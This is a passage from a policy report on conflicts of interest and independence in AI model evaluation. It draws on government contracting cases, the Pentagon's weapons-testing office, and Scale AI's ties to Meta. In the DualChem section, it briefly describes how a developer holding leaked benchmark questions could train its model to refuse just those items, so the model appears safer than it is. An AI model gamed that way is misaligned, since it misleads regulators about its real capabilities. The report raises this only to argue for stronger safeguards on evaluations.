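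OPM then examined 1,100 of those 103,369 cases to see how much harm the arrangement had done. It estimated that 90.7% were complete or had a good explanation for any gap, 6.1% were incomplete but usable, and 3.2% had unacceptable gaps. OPM's inspector general reviewed 120 of the 1,100 and disagreed with OPM's acceptance of 21 (McFarland, 2015, *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment*). Thirteen had unexplained gaps, and five lacked a police or employment record. For the other three, OPM could not produce older files that might have contained warning signs.

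OPM conceded that the five cases had missing records but argued that the gaps had little practical effect, because none of the agencies that received the sampled cases had asked it to reopen one. McFarland had not assessed how serious the gaps were, and his error rate did not apply to all 103,369 cases. The harm may therefore have been modest, although someone reading an incomplete file does not always know what is missing.

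McFarland's other objection is more useful for AI testing. OPM had concluded that USIS did not seem to have closed bad cases on purpose, but it had sampled only dumped cases. Without properly reviewed cases for comparison, it could not tell what difference the dumping made. Skipping the review did little damage if 9% of properly reviewed cases also had faults, but a lot of damage if only 1% did. OPM had also paid for the work and rewarded the firm, which gave it a reason to find the work acceptable.

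Blake Percival, a USIS executive, filed the lawsuit in 2011 under a law that lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. The Justice Department joined the suit in 2013. OPM let both contracts end in September 2014 and decided that federal staff would review every case. The firm's parent company filed for bankruptcy, and in 2015 the companies settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. They paid the government nothing and admitted no guilt, according to Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015). No court ruled on the allegations.

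### The case for using contractors

The agencies probably could not have expanded fast enough after 2001 without contractors. New analysts and case officers needed years of training, while a retired officer could start almost at once. Sanders compared contractors to military reserves, which a government can call up in an emergency and send home afterwards. Some of the languages and scientific skills the agencies needed were also so rare that hiring a permanent employee for each made little sense.

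Some scholars also doubt that contractors care more about money and less about the public than officials do. Morten Hansen argues in *Intelligence Contracting* (2014) that contractors who work alongside intelligence staff have motives close to those of the staff. Damien Van Puyvelde's *Outsourcing US Intelligence* (2019) warns against treating the two groups as opposites. This is plausible, since many contractors had spent their careers in the agencies and some later went back.

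But a firm can behave badly even if most of its employees are conscientious. Percival, who sued USIS, worked there himself. His colleagues may have cared about national security as much as any official, but the firm's budget targets still rewarded sending cases out unread. Hansen's argument is therefore a good reason not to distrust individual contractors, but a weaker reason to let a firm check its own work.

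### Contracting, secrecy or weak management?

The poor inventory was mostly a failure of management, since agencies could have kept records of their calculations and agreed on one way to count. Contracting made counting somewhat harder, because under a fixed-price contract the buyer may not know how many people the firm uses. A Senate audit begun in 2008 found that the intelligence agencies had too few experienced people to oversee billions of dollars in purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service. Secrecy left outsiders unable to spot the errors, though it probably did not cause them.

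Secrecy did more harm than contracting in the interrogation programme. Experienced interrogators outside the CIA could not criticise methods they did not know about, and the CIA did not brief most members of its Senate oversight committee until September 2006. Contracting also did harm, because it gave the psychologists who had designed the programme a large financial stake in continuing it. But officials approved the techniques, and the committee found that CIA headquarters wanted the harsh treatment of Abu Zubaydah to continue after the team on site thought it highly unlikely that he had the information the CIA was seeking. Replacing the psychologists with salaried staff would have removed the financial conflict of interest, but it might not have stopped the programme.

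USIS is the clearest evidence against contracting itself. Much of its work was open enough that an executive could describe it in a public lawsuit, yet the alleged dumping continued for more than four years. Paying USIS by the case gave it a stronger incentive to cut corners than salaries would have. OPM made this worse by also giving USIS the final review and paying it bonuses. An AI agency that paid for each completed evaluation and hired the same company to check the results would repeat both mistakes.

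These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often contracted intelligence work fails. They also don't show whether contracted analysts make more mistakes than government ones. To find out, someone would have to compare both groups' past judgements with what happened, and the agencies would first need to know which judgements their contractors had written.

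## How does defence procurement keep testers apart from makers?

USIS could skip a check and then approve the case itself because it held both contracts. Congress has tried to prevent this conflict of interest in weapons testing. The maker of a major weapon may not help test whether it works in combat, and a separate Pentagon office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, judges the results. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has legal protection this strong. But the Pentagon cut civilian posts in the Director's office by about three-quarters in 2025, and little of the weapons-testing law seems to cover the AI models the military now buys.

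### The test office and its powers

The Senate voted 91–5 for the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to the defence secretary from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* instead traces the office to the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier that was far along in development before it had a full test programme. In 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, Congress had the office oversee live-fire tests too, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

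The armed services still run most of the tests. The law on the director's job, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether typical military users could use the equipment to fight. For example, a radar may work for the engineers who built it but be useless to a new recruit in the rain.

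The same law is meant to protect the director from people who want the weapon. The president chooses a civilian, without regard to party, and the Senate must approve the choice. The president can dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see any Pentagon test record, and can take concerns to the defence secretary without anyone's approval. Until 1993 the law went slightly further, requiring the director to report to the secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval".

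The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the director to approve the test plan for a major programme in writing, including its budget, before testing starts. Afterwards the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress's defence committees must get the same report as the defence secretary, who can add comments but can't edit it. The Pentagon cannot move from a small first production run to full production until the committees have the report.

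The director has no veto, however, so the Pentagon can send Congress a damning report and still buy the weapon. It can also put a weapon into use early, with the report following "as soon as practicable". William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was "the hammer" that made the services test thoroughly, because it would tell Congress if they did not. In Bovens's terms, Congress is the forum, and the law ensures that Congress hears from the tester as well as the buyer.

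### Who may not take part in a test

Title 10 also restricts who can work on the test of a major weapon. The maker's employees may not help conduct it. The director may not hire advisers on a system's test if they helped to develop, produce or test that system for the armed forces or for another contractor. The director can waive this restriction on advisers by stating in writing that the adviser will be impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver. The director cannot waive a third rule, which bars a firm that worked on the system from helping to set the criteria for judging it, unless the firm's only role was testing for the government.

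A similar law for AI would stop a developer from running the government's test of its own model or choosing the pass mark. It would also bar an evaluator from advising the government about a model it had tested for the developer, unless an official signed a waiver that someone else would then check. Several of the firms that governments hire today might need such a waiver.

As an exception, the maker's employees may take part in a test to the extent that they will operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. This makes sense for a mechanic who will travel with a radar, but it would cause trouble in AI testing. An AI developer often runs its model on computers it controls and keeps updating the model, so its engineers could claim a place in much of the test.

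The programme's managers pay for a weapon's test from the weapon's own budget, but the director decides beforehand whether the sum is enough and how many of the weapons to buy for testing. This makes the arrangement less of a flaw than it sounds, and similar to the current system in Gujarat, where factories pay for their audits but cannot choose the auditor.

### The contractor inside the test office

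The office that keeps makers away from tests has relied heavily on contractors. It spent much of its money on the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), as well as on MITRE, the defence contractor CACI and universities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. IDA does this work through a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which faces limits on outside work. LaPlante said such experts are hard to find.

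IDA analyses test results and stores the Pentagon's raw test data. In December 2025 Congress specified what FFRDC staff may do for the director, including planning tests, analysing data, and drafting test reports. If IDA drafts a report that nobody on the director's staff can properly check, IDA has in effect made the director's decision, even if it has no financial interest in the weapon.

### The 2025 cuts

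On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he promised to save more than $300 million a year.

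Counts of the earlier staff differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gave 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Either way, salaries could account for only a small part of the $300 million saving, which comes to about $3.1 million for each of the 96 posts the order removed. Most of it must have come from contracts and other spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that 100 to 200 contract staff would go.

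Hegseth argued that oversight causes delays, and that soldiers who wait years for a weapon are also at risk. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it burdensome, and said that scaling back its work might make sense because its scope had grown over the years. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. He and another former official suspected that the cuts were meant to hurry through projects such as the Golden Dome missile shield.

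The remaining staff later told GAO's auditors that they had more weapons programmes to oversee than before, including some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). They said that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults as a result. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that the auditors reported a greater risk of such faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one.

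The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The drop partly reflects finished tests, cancellations and mergers. The Pentagon also has a fast track for new weapons, known as the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

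When contractor support ended suddenly, the office's staff had trouble getting the test data for about two months because IDA held it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data. An AI agency could lose access to its evidence in the same way if a contractor kept the test questions and raw results, even if the two never had a dispute.

The office has since recovered a little, to 45 civilian posts by September 2025 and the same number in January 2026. Congress now requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job and to pay for FFRDC support, but the secretary initially decides how much is enough. As of May 2026, the office's report to Congress on how the reorganisation had affected testing was overdue.

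The public can also see less than before. According to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story, by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website on the orders of the new director, Amy Henninger. An official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together the military's weaknesses from the reports. That worry is plausible, since a computer can now search thousands of pages for a pattern. But some of the reports had been public for decades, and POGO found in mid-August that anyone with the old addresses could still reach the files on the site.

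Warren's office argues in its letter that Congress always intended the public to see these reports. The law requires the director to give Congress a version free of restrictions on sharing, but it does not require the Pentagon to publish it. Without publication, Congress can still question the director, but outside engineers and journalists, who might notice what a busy committee misses, have less information. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing its own safety reports has a similar effect.

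After the cuts, the director was still formally independent, because the rules on appointment, dismissal and access to the secretary had not changed. But the director had lost staff, data and an audience. A law to protect an AI testing body would therefore need to cover its budget and records as well as its right to speak.

### Three kinds of conflict

The ban on using the maker's staff applies only to major weapons. For most other contracts, including ordinary ones for AI testing, the government relies on its general rules about organisational conflicts of interest. These conflicts arise when a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. American procurement law usually sorts them into three kinds, following a 1995 GAO decision on a military health-care contract.

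Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps write the rules of a competition that it, or a company it is tied to, could win. Suppose a firm designs the benchmark that an agency will use to choose a language model, and also sells a product built on one of the candidates. The firm could favour questions that its own product answers well, perhaps unintentionally, because people tend to write tests for the abilities they know best.

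Impaired objectivity arises when a firm has to judge something in which it has a stake. USIS had this problem when it reviewed its own background checks. An evaluator would have it if it tested a model for the government while earning half its income from the model's developer.

Unequal access to information harms competitors. An evaluator that tests an unreleased model for CAISSI may learn how its safeguards work and where they fail. It could use that knowledge to win a contract from a rival developer, or to outbid another evaluator that had never seen the model.

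The remedies differ too. A firm can deal with unequal access by keeping staff who have inside information away from those who write its bids, or the agency can give every bidder the same information. Separating teams does much less to fix impaired objectivity, because both teams work for the same owner and a harsh report by one can lose the other a customer. The agency usually has to hire someone else for the whole job or for the sensitive part of it. To prevent biased ground rules, the agency can bar the firm that designed a test from any competition the test will decide.

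Finding a contractor without a conflict of interest is much harder when only three organisations in the country can run the test, and all of them have worked for developers, than when the government is buying office furniture. An agency might then reasonably accept the conflict, provided that it discloses it and has another team check the results.

The rules on conflicts of interest are unsettled. Traditionally, the official who awards a contract looks for serious conflicts beforehand and tries to avoid, neutralise or reduce them. In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which required the council in charge of the FAR to provide clearer definitions, examples and standard disclosure clauses within 18 months. The council published a proposal in January 2025, about six months late. That April, before the council had finished,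 the White House ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR.

The examples matter because an official who buys both laboratory equipment and AI tests may not realise that a firm's assessment of a model could be biased if the firm also sells training data to the model's developer.

### A conflict worth $78

*United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* shows how hard it can be to punish a conflict of interest after the event. In 1992 and 1999, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired the firm (SAIC) to help it decide whether nuclear sites could release slightly radioactive materials, such as scrap metal, for reuse. SAIC's analysis of the risk to the public would inform any new rules. The contracts restricted conflicts of interest, and SAIC assured the commission that it had none. But it had business ties to companies that stood to gain from recycling the material, and one of its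 employees took part in a recyclers' trade association.

This was a problem of impaired objectivity, and a similar one could arise in AI. A regulator hired a technical firm to estimate a danger it could not easily measure itself, while the firm had dealings with companies that would have preferred a low estimate.

The Justice Department sued SAIC in 2004 for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act, which prohibits cheating the government and which Percival later used against USIS. In 2008 a jury found SAIC liable on both grounds and awarded $78 for the breach and about $2 million for the false claims. The Act triples damages for false claims, and with penalties the total came to roughly $6.5 million.

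In December 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the $78 but threw out the rest of the award and sent the false-claims case back to the lower court. It agreed with the government that a firm can make a false claim by asking for payment while hiding its breach of a condition that mattered to the client, but it found two mistakes in what the trial judge had told the jury.

One mistake in the instructions was to let the jury add together facts known to different employees and conclude that SAIC had knowingly lied, even if no single person knew enough to see that its assurances were false. In a big firm, the scientist who advises the regulator may never have met the manager who sells to industry. The court said the government could still win by showing that a company had recklessly avoided finding out. An agency that hires a large AI evaluator would do well to make one senior person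 responsible for knowing about any conflicts, by having that person search for them and sign the result.

The other mistake had in effect let the jury treat SAIC's work as worthless, although the commission had received the studies it paid for. The appeals court said the government had to show how much the conflict had reduced the work's value. That could be nearly impossible for an AI assessment, because a conflicted evaluator might report the right score, and the government would then have to put a price on not being able to trust it.

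SAIC's contracts had a conflict clause, and a jury found that the firm had broken it. But by the time of the appeal, 18 years after the first contract, only $78 of the award remained. A frontier model may be obsolete within one year, so it makes more sense to look for conflicts before the work starts than to rely on the courts afterwards.

### Who tests the AI that the military buys?

In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and buys AI for the armed forces, hired Scale AI to develop a way to test large language models for military use. The work included test sets based on military tasks, such as organising findings from reports written after an operation. Such tests are sensible to buy because a model that does well on school examinations may be poor at reading a field report full of abbreviations.

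Scale was capable of the work, but it was an awkward choice because it made much of its money by supplying training data to AI developers and sold the military its own software built on language models. In March 2025 another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI in military planning. Meta, which also develops AI, has owned nearly half of Scale since that summer.

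Scale could face all three kinds of conflict: it could write tests that suited its own products, judge models made by its customers, or learn things about the military's needs that rival bidders did not know. No public evidence shows that it did any of this. But if language models were major weapons, a firm that helped build one could not help set the criteria for its operational test.

In 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for proposals for a project called Mystic Depot, which Jamison (2026) describes in *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. One part is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any AI model, runs tests on it and writes up the results. The other is a method for creating benchmarks at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. Vendors have to show how to break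 a mission into measurable tasks, score them clearly, and use open models to set a fair baseline.

Parts of this design would limit a contractor's influence. The harness has to work with models from any company, and the government is supposed to define the benchmarks. If officials learn the method and write the questions themselves, which the training materials requested under Mystic Depot should help them do, they could replace the vendor later without starting again. But the vendor's method will shape which abilities officials think of testing, and a vendor that also sold models would have a reason to make its own models look good.

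The usual conflict rules may also not apply to Mystic Depot. The Defense Innovation Unit published the request as a commercial solutions opening, a fast procedure that usually leads to an "other transaction". This is a flexible type of agreement that the FAR does not cover, so officials can include conflict terms, but the standard rules do not require them to.

In July 2025 the CDAO awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop uses of frontier AI for national security. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than these four awards had allowed. She doubted that the models would meet normal defence standards for critical work, and linked the haste to the cuts at the test office. She acknowledged that some research projects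 do not need full testing, but the CDAO had said that these awards would address critical national security challenges.

Several bodies could test such a model, but none is clearly required to. CAISI looks for dangers such as help with weapons, not at whether a model gives a commander accurate advice. The NSA's classified benchmarks concern hacking. The CDAO can run tests, but it also wants the military to adopt AI quickly, so giving it the job would put the buyer and the tester back in the same office. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that a separate Pentagon office set up to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

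The law lets the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation designate a programme as major even if it costs too little to qualify automatically. For an AI system that the military planned to use in combat, the director would then have to approve the test plan and report the results to Congress. The ban on the maker's staff might still not apply, because it covers a narrower group of weapon systems. The director would also need people who understand language models, but the 2025 reorganisation closed the part of the office that dealt with emerging technologies.

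## How independent are the private evaluators?

Scale AI, which built language-model tests for the Pentagon, signed a joint research agreement with CAISSI in February 2025. That June, Meta, a developer whose models CAISSI might want to test, bought nearly half of Scale. The first benchmark Scale and CAISSI built under the agreement, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. It tests how well AI models answer chemistry questions that could serve either research or harm. Nobody has shown that Meta's stake affected the benchmark. An unusual amount is public about this relationship, which includes several ties that other evaluators have in weaker forms.

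### What Meta bought

Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025). The shares carry no votes, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to work on AI at Meta but stayed on Scale's board. Meta had been a Scale customer since 2019. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, said the deal would substantially expand the two companies' business together.

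Meta's business with Scale may matter more than its shares in the company. Meta can't vote to punish Scale for an embarrassing test result, but it could buy less training data. Any money Scale's staff made from the deal is a weaker reason to favour Meta. Scale planned to distribute some of the $14.3 billion to shareholders and holders of vested equity, but those already paid would keep the money even if Meta's next model tested badly.

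Scale has reasons to please other developers too. Google and OpenAI said after the deal that they would look for other data suppliers, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. But *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists both as clients of the team that refines developers' models. Scale had just cut dozens of jobs from that team as it reorganised around business and government clients. An evaluator that sells to several rival developers has less reason to favour any one of them, though it might still prefer results that are acceptable to the whole industry.

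When NIST signed the agreement with Scale, Meta was already a Scale customer and a minor shareholder through a May 2024 funding round. A check for conflicts of interest could have found both ties, but not the far larger stake that Meta bought four months later. Under the EU's rules on independent experts, the Commission would have to consider Meta's shareholding and Wang's board seat before appointing Scale to evaluate a Meta model. The American agreement is not a purchase, so procurement rules on conflicts do not automatically apply, although the agreement may have its own terms on them.

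### What DualChem found

DualChem has 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, including how to design, make and purify molecules. Chemists wrote them to resemble ordinary research questions, because someone could use the same procedure for beneficial or harmful purposes. Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the models got about 50% right on average, and the best got about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.

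The models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous each question was also matched the experts' only weakly.

Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much help a novice could get (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But the people in the comparison had chemistry degrees, so it is a poor guide to how much a model could help someone with no training. The 16-point gain is also less than a doubling, so whether it is alarming depends on the threshold an agency has chosen.

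These findings are unflattering to the developers that buy Scale's data, which is some evidence that Scale is not generally lenient towards the industry. The evidence is not strong, because alarming results also help to sell more tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about.

An average also doesn't show how Scale treated any single developer. Its announcement links to the models' results but doesn't name a model or mention Meta, so a reader can't tell whether Scale tested Meta's models. Either Scale graded a company that owns 49% of it, or the benchmark's first results left out a major American developer. One sentence in the announcement could have clarified this and disclosed Meta's stake.

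Who controls the questions also matters. Fenkell said it was important that the models had never seen them, since a model does misleadingly well on a test it has learned from. But Scale also sells training data to some of the companies with the most to gain from seeing the questions. A developer that had them could make its model look safer than it was by training it to refuse those 600 questions while still answering similar ones. There is no sign that this has happened.

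### The separation that Scale promised

Scale has published some protections against Meta's influence. A week after the deal, Lennon and Levinson (2025), in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, promised that Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. They said Wang would take no part in daily management and that the company's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, meaning that directors stay out of decisions where their interests conflict. Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) quotes Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, as saying Meta had no "preferential access" to anything.

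Scale's promises, if kept, deal fairly well with unequal access to information. A rival developer would have some assurance that its secrets would not reach Meta, and the leak of test questions described above would break Scale's own rules. The promises do much less about impaired objectivity, since a Scale employee who had never shared a file with Meta would still know that Meta owned half the company and bought its data. Lennon and Levinson were responding to customers' worries about confidentiality and did not discuss how Scale would test a Meta model. The outside certifications they cite concern security, so those would not reveal a slanted benchmark either.

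The government had some influence over DualChem. Fenkell said the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Sehwag writes that CAISSI and other government specialists helped set the benchmark's scope and question categories. Fenkell also said that the government "has to be the one to make the analysis" and the policy decisions. That is the right division of labour, but Scale has already published its own analysis, which suggests that training models to refuse dangerous requests may not be enough. An official who reads the results will probably read Scale's account of them first. CAISSI has its own chemistry and biology team, so it is better placed than most agencies to disagree with Scale's analysis.

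### The same people on several projects

Scale is unusual because a developer owns part of it. More commonly, an evaluator works with developers and governments at the same time, or the same few specialists appear on one project after another.

SecureBio, which builds tests for both CAISSI and the EU's AI Office, has also done research with Scale. Their joint study (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, using several models and biology benchmarks. Fifteen of the 19 authors did the work at Scale or SecureBio. If the AI Office asked SecureBio to assess a Meta model, a careful official would want to know about the study and who paid for it, even though it does not give Meta leverage over SecureBio.

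Two of the SecureBio authors, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, helped to run a study and also to write two standards for the field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests, and AEF-1 lays down minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Nedungadi and Donoughe are probably among the best people for each job, but a method that their circle considers sound might get little criticism from outside it.

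STREAM's other authors include staff of METR, an evaluator, and GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI is also a subcontractor in the group that FAR.AI leads for the AI Office. That group will shape the Office's reporting procedures for chemical and biological risks, so GovAI and SecureBio will work for a regulator on a subject on which their staff have already advised developers. Their earlier advice is public, which makes it easier to see whether they simply repeat it to the Office.

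METR and Apollo Research carry out some safety evaluations in partnership with developers, according to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*. FAR.AI describes itself as an independent non-profit, but *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* does not state whether developers also pay it. The consortium will help set thresholds for the whole industry, so a list of each member's developer clients would be more useful than FAR.AI's description of itself as independent.

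A government may hire an evaluator without adding conflict-of-interest terms specific to the work. In 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, hired Faculty to study ways around models' safeguards. The order form, the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024), lists "None" under special terms. It incorporates the government's standard terms, which may cover conflicts in general, but the institute added nothing for a contractor that might also work for the developers whose safeguards it was studying. The form also names two key subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, so a full check for conflicts would have to cover all three companies.

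### Money from foundations

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the AI companies they assess. Donations are an unpredictable alternative to developers' fees. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. Wang sits on Scale's board as its founder, but he works for Meta, so Scale violates the spirit of the second condition.

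A foundation is less likely than a developer to want a model to pass, but it may have views about which dangers matter. One that fears engineered pandemics will pay for tests of biological risk, and the evaluators it supports may come to see biological risk as the main problem. If several evaluators share a funder, a government should give their agreement a little less weight than it would give to agreement among unconnected evaluators.

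Readers can sometimes trace this money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the field, acknowledges support from the foundations Good Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and MacArthur, along with American public funders, and discloses that one of its authors has a Microsoft fellowship. These disclosures are good practice and take only a few lines, but a reader would still need to look elsewhere to learn which evaluators the same foundations support.

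### When developers hire the testers

A developer can also acquire an evaluator's knowledge by hiring its people. Virtue AI, a security start-up whose products included automated red-teaming, had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. In June 2026 Meta hired three of its founders and other members of its team on undisclosed terms, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Four months later Meta let them go. A spokesman said the arrangement had not worked out and attributed this to clashing work styles, according to Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026).

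One day before the Axios story, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Meta was the last major American developer that had not agreed to federal review. The timing was awkward for the government, because Meta was hiring people who had worked with its standards agency while still resisting a review of its own models. There may have been nothing wrong with this, and a developer that hires security experts may well end up with safer models. Confidentiality agreements could have covered whatever the Virtue staff had learned about Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, but the staff would still remember anything they had learned about how other companies' safeguards fail.

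Staff have also moved from Scale. Nathaniel Li worked on the biology study with SecureBio while he was at Scale. He is now one of two contacts for Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which concludes that the company's existing safeguards are adequate for that model, partly because the model reliably refuses hazardous chemistry and biology requests. Li's experience presumably made the report better. But people still working for an evaluator may hope to join a developer next year, which gives them a personal reason not to offend it, even if the evaluator takes no money from developers.

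Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. The field changes so fast that a specialist who had to stay away from testing for two years would come back with out-of-date skills. A shorter ban on assessing one's former or future employer would do much less harm.

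### Dependence on access

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer may still need that company's permission to do its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. By this standard, a team that can publish freely about one model is not fully independent if the developer can deny it access to the next.

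Adan and colleagues studied 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators had at most partial independence when they designed a test but did not control the computers, data, funding or model access it required. The sample is small and the projects differ from national security testing, but evaluators there are dependent in a similar way. Developers decide who can see their unreleased models, and an evaluator who fears losing access may soften a finding without being asked.

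Public bodies can also lack control over a test. Adan and colleagues cite the EU's AI Office as an example of an institute that ran tests others had designed, in the joint exercises of the international network of AI testing bodies. That slightly weakens the evidence that the Office could check a contractor's work on cybersecurity, because running a test takes less expertise than designing one.

Developers see outside testing as theirs to arrange when it suits them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", and describes how its member firms use them "where appropriate". Meta kept even the American government waiting by refusing federal review in June 2026. It agreed to a voluntary framework in August, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington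 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't see what access the developers agreed to give, or on what conditions they might withdraw it.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators and research organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in a standard called AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the forum's founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. SecureBio is also one of the AI Office's contractors, so the Office has endorsed rules that its own supplier helped to write.

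The group of authors is small here too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names seven of AEF-1's authors, four of whom also worked on the auditing proposals of Brundage and colleagues.

Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1 as covering access, resources, the evaluator's control over its analysis, and openness about methods. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally should see its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It should also control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. An evaluator that got a model three days before its release, or that had to let the developer edit its conclusions, would have trouble claiming to meet these conditions.

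AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators at least signal any potential conflicts in how they produce and report their results.

Even when an evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest, readers usually can't see its contracts, so they have to trust that the list is complete. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a conflict. A current payment from the developer obviously does, but a joint study with a company the developer partly owns, or a job offer that a tester is considering, might not.

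AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so it can also miss incentives that carry over from one evaluation to the next. An evaluator could have full access, plenty of time and complete control over its report, and still soften its findings to get the same terms for the next model. Adan and colleagues make the related point that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing.

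Their own definition also has a gap. It covers influence from developers and from whoever provides the computers, data or funding for a test, but it does not clearly cover a government that provides none of these and still decides who gets the next contract. An agency that hires an evaluator should therefore not assume that being independent of developers proves the evaluator is independent of the agency.

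### Has anyone measured bias?

The ties described above are documented, but no study appears to have measured whether AI evaluators favour the companies or governments they depend on. Research on pollution auditors, town auditors and credit-rating teams suggests that some bias is likely, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be in AI or which evaluators would have it.

Bias would be hard to detect even in a benchmark, where every answer has a score. If Scale had reported false scores for a model, CAISI could detect this by rerunning the same 600 questions. A slanted choice of questions would be much harder to spot. If a model would get half of all questions of this kind right, its scores on two fair sets of 600 questions could differ by nearly six percentage points without the difference being statistically significant at the usual 5% level (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.057). An evaluator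 could therefore, perhaps unintentionally, pick questions that made a favoured model look three points less capable of dangerous chemistry, and nobody could tell from the scores.

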